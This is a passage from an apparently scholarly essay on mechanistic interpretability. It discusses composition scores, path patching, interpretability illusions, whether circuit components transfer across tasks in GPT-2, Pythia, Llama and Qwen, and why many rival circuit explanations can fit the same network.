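Researchers can also look for connections without running the model. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score, which measures whether one head writes in directions that another reads. Richard Zhe Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (August 2026) extends the score to every pair of components that could communicate. (This Wang is not one of those who studied the IOI circuit and function vectors.) The score, $C$, is the size of the matrix product $RW$ divided by the product of the sizes of $R$ and $W$, which is the same form as Mechanistic Validity's connection score.

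For two heads, $W$ is the matrix that maps the writer's input to its output. $R$ depends on which of the reader's inputs is being considered. For keys it is the reader's combined query-key matrix, for queries the transpose of that matrix, and for values the reader's value-output matrix. If the writer wrote to a single direction and the reader read from a single direction at 60 degrees to it, $C$ would be 0.5.

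Richard Zhe Wang proves that $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ for components with random orientations, where $d$ is the width of the stream, and derives how much it varies by chance. Scoring above chance means little in a trained model, since nearly half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small score at least two standard deviations above it. He therefore compares each pair with other pairs of the same kind and distance apart, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads.

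One connection appears in both the map and the path patching results, though the two methods have little in common. In the map, head 4.11 scores highest among the heads that write to each induction head's keys. Wang and colleagues had already found 4.11 by patching the Induction Heads' keys.

He then grouped the heads into five communities by their connections. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five heads that behave as induction heads. To test this community, he gave the model strings of random tokens that repeat once and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, and freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9 per cent.

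This is good evidence that the weights group together heads that contribute to induction, including some that the usual test for induction heads misses. It is much weaker evidence for any particular connection, because the ablation silenced each head's entire output. The 25 additional heads might provide input to the induction heads, replace them when they fail, or copy tokens by another route.

In a further experiment he used the scores to choose two directions in the stream and deleted them at every layer. In GPT-2 small this removed 92.3 per cent of the advantage on repeated tokens and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which makes the right next token about five times less probable on average. In Pythia-6.9B it removed 89.5 per cent but raised the ordinary loss by 8.6, a factor of more than 5,000. A model that damaged can hardly predict text at all, so its loss of induction is poor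 evidence that the two directions serve induction in particular.

Like the connection score, the map shows only which channels the weights permit. Two heads may have perfectly aligned matrices, but the first can't pass information to the second if the second doesn't attend to the positions where the first writes. Richard Zhe Wang also checked whether connected neurons are active together, and found a median correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text for strongly connected pairs, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is consistent with the connections being in use, but a shared input could also produce the correlation.

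A low score doesn't rule out a connection either. The signal may use only a few of the directions the two heads share, or pass through an MLP. In GPT-2 small, 65 per cent of head pairs score well below chance for connections through values, yet the IOI circuit sends its position signal to the S-Inhibition Heads through this kind of connection. A researcher could use the weights to decide which connections to patch first, but would still need to patch them to learn which ones the model uses on a given task.

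### What the corrupted input hides

As with ordinary activation patching, what the experiment can find depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with the number prompts, where GPT-2 small follows the hyphen with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. When they added noise to what head 5.6 received, the figure fell to 82.5 per cent, and for head 6.1 to 83.9. When they used a different number instead of noise, it stayed at 88.0 and 88.3. They speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. If so, swapping one number for another doesn't change the heads' output, and the heads are left out of the diagram.

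Two papers can therefore both use path patching to study "the IOI circuit" and test different connections. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names in the sentence, while Andersen and colleagues replaced only the second mention of the subject, turning "John bought a drink for" into "Alex bought a drink for". Andersen and colleagues' original and altered sentences both begin with Mary and John, so a connection that only carries the name "Mary" forward carries the same thing in both runs. Patching it would have no effect, even though the model could not answer without it.

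### Routes that the network does not use

Sometimes experimenters patch only part of a component's output, such as the direction that represents position. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected change by activating a normally dormant pathway.

A simple example is a layer that holds three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, for an input $x$. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals $x$ and comes from the third number. The first number follows the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. The layer holds $(1, 0, 1)$ when $x = 1$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ when $x = 5$. Suppose we patch a value from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The average of those two numbers rises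 from 0.5 to 2.5, so the patch adds 2 to both and produces $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had changed to 5.

An experimenter who saw this result would wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries the input to the output in normal operation. Patching the first number alone changes nothing, and neither does patching the second, which is zero in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and in tests of factual recall. They suggest removing the part of the direction that later components cannot read and checking whether the effect disappears. If it does, the patch was using a dormant route. They do not reject the method altogether, and they present a direction for the IOI position signal that holds up under such scrutiny.

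Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They say it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so the check would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

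The reply makes it harder to treat the check as decisive, but the three-number example is still a problem for anyone describing a mechanism. Craver and colleagues required that an experiment keep a component's activity to the kind and range of values it shows in normal operation. Setting the second number to 2 fails this condition, because that number is always zero. Path patching with whole outputs is safer here, since it would replace $(1, 0, 1)$ with $(5, 0, 5)$, which the layer does produce. It is not entirely safe, because it still combines one head's output from one sentence with other heads' outputs from another, a combination the network may never produce by itself.

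### From influence to activity

If a connection passes all of these tests, we know that one component influences another, that the influence matters to the answer, and that it uses a normal route. We still don't know which activity the arrow between them represents. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses path patching to compare models trained in different languages, acknowledges that the method on its own only identifies important heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise define localization to exclude what the parts compute.

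Head 10.7 illustrates the difference. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) repeated the IOI analysis with ordinary activation patching and found, as Wang and colleagues had, that this head pushes against the right answer. It calls 10.7 a "backup head", whereas Wang and colleagues call it a Negative Name Mover. These labels describe nearly opposite roles. The patching result doesn't show which label is correct, but tests of what the head writes favour Wang and colleagues' label.

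Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, went further towards identifying what each connection carries. They trained a small transformer on puzzles that define symbols as colours, such as A = red and D = pink, and show by example what an operation does to them. The model then has to apply the operation to a new combination. One attention head, the Output Head, attends to the colour that the model should give next. To find what supplies its keys, they froze its queries and ablated all but one of the heads in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the puzzle. They did this for each encoder head in turn, measuring how often the Output Head still attended to the right colour.

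This led them to a head that connects each colour with its symbol. They then patched the longer path that runs through this head's values to the Output Head's keys, and found an earlier head that connects each symbol with its copy in the question. They hypothesised that the path carries the symbol's place in the question. When they plotted the activations, those for symbols in the same place clustered together at all three stages. Ablating the earlier head and another with a similar function destroyed the clusters at the next stage, and ablating the head that connects colours with symbols, together with its counterpart, destroyed them in the Output Head's keys.

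Each arrow in this chain stands for a specific activity. A symbol picks up its place in the question, the colour picks up that place from the symbol, and the Output Head uses that place to find the colour. The clusters show only that the information is present, so testing whether the Output Head uses it requires an intervention with a predictable result. If the account is right, giving red the place that belongs to pink should make the head choose red where it would have chosen pink. Tang and colleagues report that edits based on their circuit steer the model's answers as predicted.

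Researchers who work on causal abstraction call this kind of experiment an interchange intervention. They replace a component's value with one from another input and use the component's supposed meaning to predict the new answer. Path patching usually tests whether the answer stays the same when everything outside the proposed paths changes. A diagram could pass that test even if the verb on every arrow were wrong, because the verbs aren't used in the test.

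## Does a component keep its role in other tasks?

Changing the task is another way to test the verbs in a circuit diagram. If the Name Movers in GPT-2 small copy whatever they attend to, as the general verb "copies" implies, they should also do so in sentences without an indirect object. Testing this requires prompts other than the IOI ones. It is also unclear what a failure would mean, since a head could behave differently on other tasks and still belong to the IOI mechanism.

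Researchers use the word "transfer" for three experiments that can give different answers. The names in the table are working labels.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Component reuse | Finds the circuits for two tasks separately and compares their heads | The tasks share parts, and perhaps roles |
| Circuit transfer | Measures the faithfulness of a circuit on prompts other than those used to find it | The same components and connections are enough for both sets of prompts |
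| State transfer | Copies a component's activation from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another | The activation specifies the computation in a form that works in a new context |

Two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently, so that neither task's circuit works on the other task. A head's output can also fail to transfer between prompts even though the head works the same way on every prompt. Suppose the output means that the answer is the fourth word. If an experimenter copies it into the network's run on a sentence whose fourth word is "the", it will point to a useless word, even though the head's role has not changed.

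### The same heads in a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made an early comparison of two circuits. They were responding to the worry that a model might handle every task differently, which would make a full set of circuits no easier to understand than the model itself. Each prompt in their second task, Colored Objects, gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, and first reproduced the IOI circuit there.

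The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78 per cent) belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The shared heads also do similar work in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads attend to a colour and copy it. The two mover heads that matter most for colours, 15.14 and 16.15, also copy names in the IOI task.

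The circuits differ in how the repetition guides the mover heads. In the IOI task, inhibition heads (the S-Inhibition Heads of the original circuit) steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads collect information from the question and steer the movers towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these "content gatherers" from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

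The inhibition heads are still active in Colored Objects, but they do not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues therefore tried to repair the circuit by forcing the three inhibition heads, and one negative mover head that also does little in this task, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the negative mover alone to 78.1 per cent.

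The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong before they could direct the heads to them. A negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was bound to help. The behaviour of the ordinary mover heads is better evidence. The experimenters did not alter these heads directly, but their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 per cent and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as one would predict from the IOI circuit. The relation between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore held in a task where the model does not normally use it.

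Less similar tasks share fewer heads. Of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium uses for the greater-than task, three belong to the IOI circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit. When the model has to name a country's capital, four of the 16 components it uses appear in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are mover heads. They attend to "France" and promote "Paris", so "copies the word it attends to" describes their activity too narrowly. Early MLP layers add information about the country at the position of "France", and the mover heads pass on the information at that position. The IOI and Colored Objects tasks don't reveal this because the information the heads pass on in those tasks is the word itself.

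Comparing lists of important heads can also hide a shared activity. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, none of the ten heads with the most direct influence on the IOI answer is among the top ten for Colored Objects. But Merullo and colleagues found that four of the ten IOI heads were mover heads in both tasks and one was a negative mover in both. These five heads kept their activity but mattered less to the answer. Heads in different models can also share an activity but have opposite effects on the same task. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps with the IOI task, whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name and reduce the model's confidence in it.

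### A circuit on other versions of its own task

Even a single task may be too broad for one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using 32 versions of four tasks. (Daking Rai did not work on the jet study.) Some IOI versions reordered the names or added a third person, and one replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the entity-binding task, a prompt gives the locations of items, as in "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and then asks what box D contains. Its versions varied, for example, the number of items or which item the prompt asks about. The other tasks were addition and completing repeated sequences.

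The models were GPT-2 small and versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each version of a task, an automated method estimated how much every connection affects the answer, and the researchers kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. To see whether the circuit from version $i$ works on version $j$, they compared it with the circuit found on $j$ itself:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

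Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the test prompts $D$. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall $\Delta$ was larger than the choice of test prompts could easily explain, typically more than about 0.06. They compared 136 pairs of versions, with the two versions in each pair differing in one respect.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
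|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one version of a task may include the mechanism for the other, or the two versions may have different mechanisms that partly overlap. Some of their results fit the first explanation well. A procedure that can single out one name among three should also work for two, and in Llama the circuit found on three-person IOI sentences scored 0.98 on two-person sentences, better than the 0.90 of the circuit found on two-person sentences. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit.

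Other results are harder to explain in this way. In Qwen, with eight items in boxes, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth item's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first. It passed because the test rejects only scores that are too low, but 1.22 means that it favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it gets the answer right without closely reproducing the model's behaviour.

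The researchers treat the seven pairs that failed both ways as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these are the comparison of names with letters in the IOI task, which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 0.27 in one direction and 0.13 in the other. The prompts may partly explain this. The letter sentences end with "Person", which has already appeared three times followed by a letter, so induction heads could promote a letter at the last position in a way the original sentences don't allow.

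At least one of the seven failures is doubtful. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item scored 0.96 on questions about the third item, while the third item's own circuit scored 1.08. The shortfall of 0.12 counted as a failure, but the eighth item's circuit came closer than the third item's to the full model's score of 1.

The pattern was similar for the circuits' connections. In the seven pairs, the two circuits shared between 30 and 48 per cent of all the connections in either. The median was 55 per cent for pairs that transferred one way and 54 per cent for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same version's prompts shared 58 per cent. The circuits in the one-way pairs were therefore almost as similar as two circuits found from samples of the same prompts, and the method could not have shown much more overlap even if the mechanisms were identical.

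Successful transfer can be misleading too, because a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI sentences, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences. Rai and colleagues then ran the same method on an even mixture of the two tasks. The mixed circuit was no larger than the others but scored 0.63 on both tasks, and 98 per cent of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit might conclude that one mechanism performs both tasks. Mixed circuits don't always work on both tasks, however. With a cruder way of ranking connections, one in Llama worked on addition but hardly at all on entity binding.

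They suggest grouping prompts on which the same connections matter before looking for circuits. This largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method therefore finds large differences between mechanisms, but it can't yet be used to tell which of the 86 one-way pairs involve two mechanisms.

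### Moving a computation into another prompt

Even when a circuit transfers to other tasks, this does not show that any one activation means what researchers say it means. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims about what attention-head activations mean in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The prompts belonged to five families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with a sixth, factual recall, as a control.

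Quirke first looked for heads that matter to one family more than to the others. The selectivity of a head $h$ was

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h),$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer on family $f$ when the head's output is zero. The five most selective heads formed a set for each model and family. In 13 of the 18 combinations the set was clearly selective, in two it also damaged other families considerably, and in three it failed. No head made the top five for two families in the same model. But this says little about reuse, because the formula marks down any head that several families need.

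Quirke then asked whether one could read the type of task from the heads' activations, and whether restoring a head's normal output would undo the damage from ablating it. The results were mostly encouraging. A simple classifier using the five heads' activations identified the type of task with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. However, random heads from the same layers did as well or better, so this result does little to distinguish the five heads from others.

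On clock-time prompts in Qwen, ablating the five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15 per cent of its former value, and did much less damage on other families of prompts. One of the five, a head in the first layer, mattered mainly while the model processed the question. Restoring its output at the question repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it, whereas restoring it where the answer appears repaired only 6 per cent. The head seemed a good candidate for one that signals the rest of the network to add.

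To test this, Quirke copied the head's activations from a prompt that asks for a time some hours *after* another into a matched prompt that asks for a time some hours *before*. If the activations carry "add", the model should shift towards the answer to the addition. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as probable. But Quirke also ran a same-computation control, in which both prompts ask for the same operation and differ in other ways. There the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The patch had transferred something about the first prompt, but not addition in particular. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer and receives only the words themselves, so its output could easily carry the numbers in the question along with the operation.

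The same-answer control uses two prompts that need different computations but have the same answer, such as 4 + 5 and 3 × 3. If the scores move just as much in this control, the patch isn't switching the computation. This mattered for comparisons in Mistral, where patching five heads reduced the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent, but the same-answer control reduced it from 72.5 to 60.0 per cent. Quirke also copied a prompt's own activations back into it to check that the procedure did no damage, and counted a transfer as successful only if the model's preferred answer changed.

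Quirke's main comparison includes eight heads or sets of heads whose output mattered while the model read the question. None passed. Three had broad effects, like the clock-time head, and the other five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way.

### When moving a state does work

A null result is informative only if the method can detect a state that does transfer. Quirke's method succeeded with a function vector built from worked examples. Adding this vector to Qwen raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent on prompts that did not say which comparison to make. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. The method could therefore supply a missing instruction, but in this test it could not override an existing one. The main experiments all required it to override an instruction.

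For that reason, Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One of them developed a compact state in its residual stream that could switch the operation. The method found this state and raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the best control. The other two models developed no such state, so Quirke could not use them to test the method. The main experiments copied the output of an attention head into a prompt with a conflicting instruction, but none of these positive results involved that procedure.

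Quirke got another negative result with a longer calculation. In Qwen, Quirke found a direction that separates addition from subtraction inside expressions of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, and added it while the model generated its answer. Whether the aim was to switch addition to subtraction or the reverse, the model gave the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. The true rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. An attempt to repeat the test in Llama broke down before it produced any evidence.

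The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Each family had 25 items and a fixed form of words, and most of the results for heads have no confidence intervals, so Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent from these models. The test may also miss such states because the rest of the network still processes the word "before" when one head's activation comes from a prompt that says "after". If several heads carry the operation together, changing one or even five of them may not be enough, just as denoising one input to an AND circuit has no effect.

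Wessel (2026), in the workshop paper *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, got far better results with an easier test, which used rules about arbitrary words. Under one rule, the third word in a pattern repeats the first ("dog, cup, dog"), and under another it repeats the second. Earlier researchers had found a three-stage circuit for such rules, in which some heads turn words into abstract variables, others work out the pattern, and the last group retrieves the right word. Google's Gemma 2-2B followed the first rule 17 per cent of the time with one example in the prompt and 99 per cent of the time with ten.

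Wessel copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, and accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent. This doesn't contradict Quirke, because both prompts followed the same rule and the copied activations had no competing instruction to override. Some of the gain may come from copying the answer itself, since the one-example prompt reused words from the longer one and copying only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67 per cent. Wessel argues that simply transferring the answer should have raised accuracy to 99 per cent, but an incomplete transfer could also fall short of that.

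Two further experiments are more convincing. In the first, Wessel patched in activations from prompts with entirely different words, and only for the heads that work out the pattern. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on the first rule was 83 per cent whether or not the words matched, so the activations must carry some information about the rule. Different words gave about two-thirds of the effect of matching words in Gemma, and about half in Qwen 3. In the second experiment, the prompt contained two words and no examples, so it didn't show which rule to follow. Gemma tended to repeat the first word when the activations came from prompts that followed the first rule, and the second word when they came from prompts that followed the second rule.

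Wessel also built function vectors for the rules. Adding the vector for the first rule to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent, but only to 13 per cent when the retrieval heads were missing. So the vector supplies an input that later heads must use to carry out the rule. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, so its values probably fell outside the normal range that Craver and colleagues require. The patches between prompts are safer on this point because they used values the network had produced itself.

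### Heads that carry a concept and heads that use it

Function vectors transfer less widely than their name suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and translation, in versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. The researchers used activation patching to find the heads with the largest effect on the answer, and built function vectors from these. They also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats.

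In all four models, the two searches shared no heads among their top five and at most four among their top 20. For the same relation, the function vector from English examples was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions, so the two had almost nothing in common.

In one of their examples, a prompt gives some pairs of antonyms, then some translations into French, and ends with "salty". Llama's top answer was the French translation. A function vector for antonyms, taken from English examples, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French examples instead promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by between 35 and 54 points. Across all the tests, function vectors had larger effects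 when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

Opiełka and colleagues use "invariance" for a representation that stays similar when the format changes. Woodward applies the term instead to a generalization that continues to hold under intervention. A head can represent a task similarly across formats without contributing much to the behaviour. When the researchers copied activations from one format into another, the heads with the largest effects were still those whose outputs form the function vectors. Choosing a circuit's parts by how consistently they represent the task would therefore leave out most of the heads with large effects on the answer.

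### What a failed transfer means

For Machamer, Darden and Craver, a part's role depends on the mechanism that contains it, so the part can have a different role in another mechanism, or none. Calcium ions, for example, trigger transmitter release in a neuron and contraction in a muscle cell, and they are components of both mechanisms. This is consistent with the regularity requirement, because a mechanism only has to work in the same way under the same conditions, and a different task is a different condition. So the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are still part of the IOI mechanism even though they are useless for naming colours.

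A new task can, however, refute a general claim about what a part does. The capital-city prompts count against the claim that a mover is a copying head, because the movers there promote a word that is not in the prompt. The narrower claim that the head copies the word it attends to in IOI sentences remains true, but it supports fewer predictions.

The problem with this defence is that a researcher could excuse any failure by saying that the conditions were different. The comparison between names and letters is a good test of the excuse, because Wang and colleagues' explanation of the IOI task should also cover "Person X" and "Person Y" if "letter" replaces "name" in it. If GPT-2 small handles those sentences in another way, the explanation covers less than the label "indirect object identification" suggests. The result doesn't directly refute their explanation, since Rai and colleagues tested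 circuits from an automated search instead of the original 26 heads. To avoid making exceptions after a failure, researchers should say which prompts their explanation covers before they test it on new ones.

Glennan's 1996 account is stricter, because it requires parts to have some reality apart from their place in the mechanism. If we take this to mean that a head should do the same thing in the same network on another kind of input, a change of activity between tasks is an objection to treating the head as a part. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium do well by this standard if we describe them as passing on the information they attend to. The inhibition heads also do fairly well. Their normal output did not help with the colour task, but when Merullo and colleagues corrected their attention, these heads affected the movers as they do in the IOI task.

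Quirke's failed attempts to copy activations don't show that any head fails the 1996 requirement. If a gear taken out of a clock still turns other gears, that is evidence that the gear is a part in its own right. Copying an activation is more like setting a gear in a second clock to the angle it had in the first. If the second clock then shows the wrong time, that doesn't make the gear any less a part. Similarly, if copying an activation fails, the researcher should give up the claim that the activation means "add", but the head may still do the same thing on both prompts.

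Glennan's later accounts require less. An attention head meets his 2002 stability requirement on any task, because its weights don't change. That account also relies on invariant generalizations, so transfer to another task can strengthen the case that a circuit is a mechanism. For example, "If the inhibition heads attend more to a word, the movers attend less to it" held for colours as well as names. Woodward would accept a generalization that held only for names, since a generalization can be invariant over a limited range, but the wider one is more useful for prediction. Glennan's minimal definition of 2017 doesn't mention other tasks, so under it a circuit that fails to transfer can still be a complete mechanism for a narrow phenomenon.

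Success in another task doesn't prove that a circuit is a mechanism either. A component that every task needs will turn up in every comparison but may be only a background condition. For example, the first MLP layer matters in GPT-2 Medium's capital-city task, but it processes every word at the start of the network, so it could matter to almost any task. Recurrence is better evidence when the researcher has predicted what the component will do in the new task and where it should do nothing. Someone might predict from the IOI and Colored Objects circuits that mover heads contribute only when the answer appears in the prompt. Head 14.14, which moves colours in GPT-2 Medium, would refute this because it also contributes to the greater-than task, where it attends to the starting year and the right answer is always a later year.

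## What follows when several decompositions pass the same tests?

A description of a circuit and a rival description of the same network can both pass every test so far. Statisticians would say that such a description is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Suppose a researcher models a relation as $y = (c + d)x$ and finds that $y$ is always $5x$. The sum $c + d$ is identifiable, because it must be 5, but $c$ and $d$ are not, because 2 and 3 fit as well as 1 and 4. More data of the same kind won't determine $c$ and $d$ individually.

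Descriptions of networks can have the same problem. Suppose a network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, $p = 2a + b$ and $q = a + 2b$. Its output is $|p - q|$, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, so the network computes XOR ("exclusive or").

| $a$, $b$ | $p$ | $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
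| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To describe each neuron as a logic gate that is either on or off, we have to choose a cut-off. If $p$ counts as on from 1 upwards, it is an OR gate. From 2 upwards it copies $a$, and if only 3 counts as on, it is an AND gate. In the same way, $q$ can be OR, a copy of $b$, or AND. That gives nine combined readings, but a reading is acceptable only if the states of the two gates determine the output. If both neurons are OR gates, for example, both are on for the inputs 0, 1 and for 1, 1, which need different outputs. Six of the nine readings fail in this way, and three survive:

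- $p$ is OR, $q$ is AND, and the output is on when $p$ is on and $q$ is off.
- $p$ is AND, $q$ is OR, and the output is on when $q$ is on and $p$ is off.
- $p$ copies $a$, $q$ copies $b$, and the last step does all the work of checking whether they differ.

### Counting the rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example was a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR. They tried both strategies that interpretability researchers use. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret its neurons. The other is to write down a candidate algorithm and then look for groups of neurons whose states match its steps. Researchers check such a match with an interchange intervention,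 which replaces the neurons' values with those from another input and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction.

A search that started from circuits found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input when run on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. A search that started from algorithms had 56 different formulas for XOR to choose from. It tried only two of them and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons that passed every intervention, including some for each formula.

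They then repeated the search on networks trained on various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30 per cent of the network. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

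These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit and the same circuit with a useless neuron added can therefore count as incompatible explanations. But double counting cannot explain why two different algorithms both passed in the same network. The problem may also extend beyond logic gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

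### Many circuits for copying

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run the same search repeatedly and see whether the result changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later paper from Méloux's group, which found that the gradient-based scores used in many automated searches vary greatly from one input to another. Makou's team kept the task the same and changed only how common the input words were. Each input consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and the model should continue with the target.

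The words came from one of four frequency bands, matched for length, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, the researchers drew three fresh sets of prompts. They ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with each set, which produced 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

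| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions (%) | Help to other bands, as a share of help to own band (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71 | 81 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67 | 93 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53 | 96 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45 | 94 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14 | 97 |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. The last column of the table shows why Makou and colleagues nevertheless call this apparent specialisation a phantom. They took the connections that appeared in only one condition and added them to the connections common to all five. The added connections helped the other bands almost as much as their own, whereas connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly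 with rare words. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the added connections turned up in all three searches for their band.

Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. The circuits also contained the same copying heads. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head appeared in the circuits from every condition. The circuits differed mostly in their extra connections. A small difference in the prompts can change which of two redundant connections ACDC keeps.

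How much the circuits seem to agree depends on whether we compare their components or their connections. When the researchers took the part common to all five conditions and kept all of its components' outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore look nearly complete when the list of connections between them is not.

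The method might be unable to detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers built a case with two. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLPs. In all six models that passed this check, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

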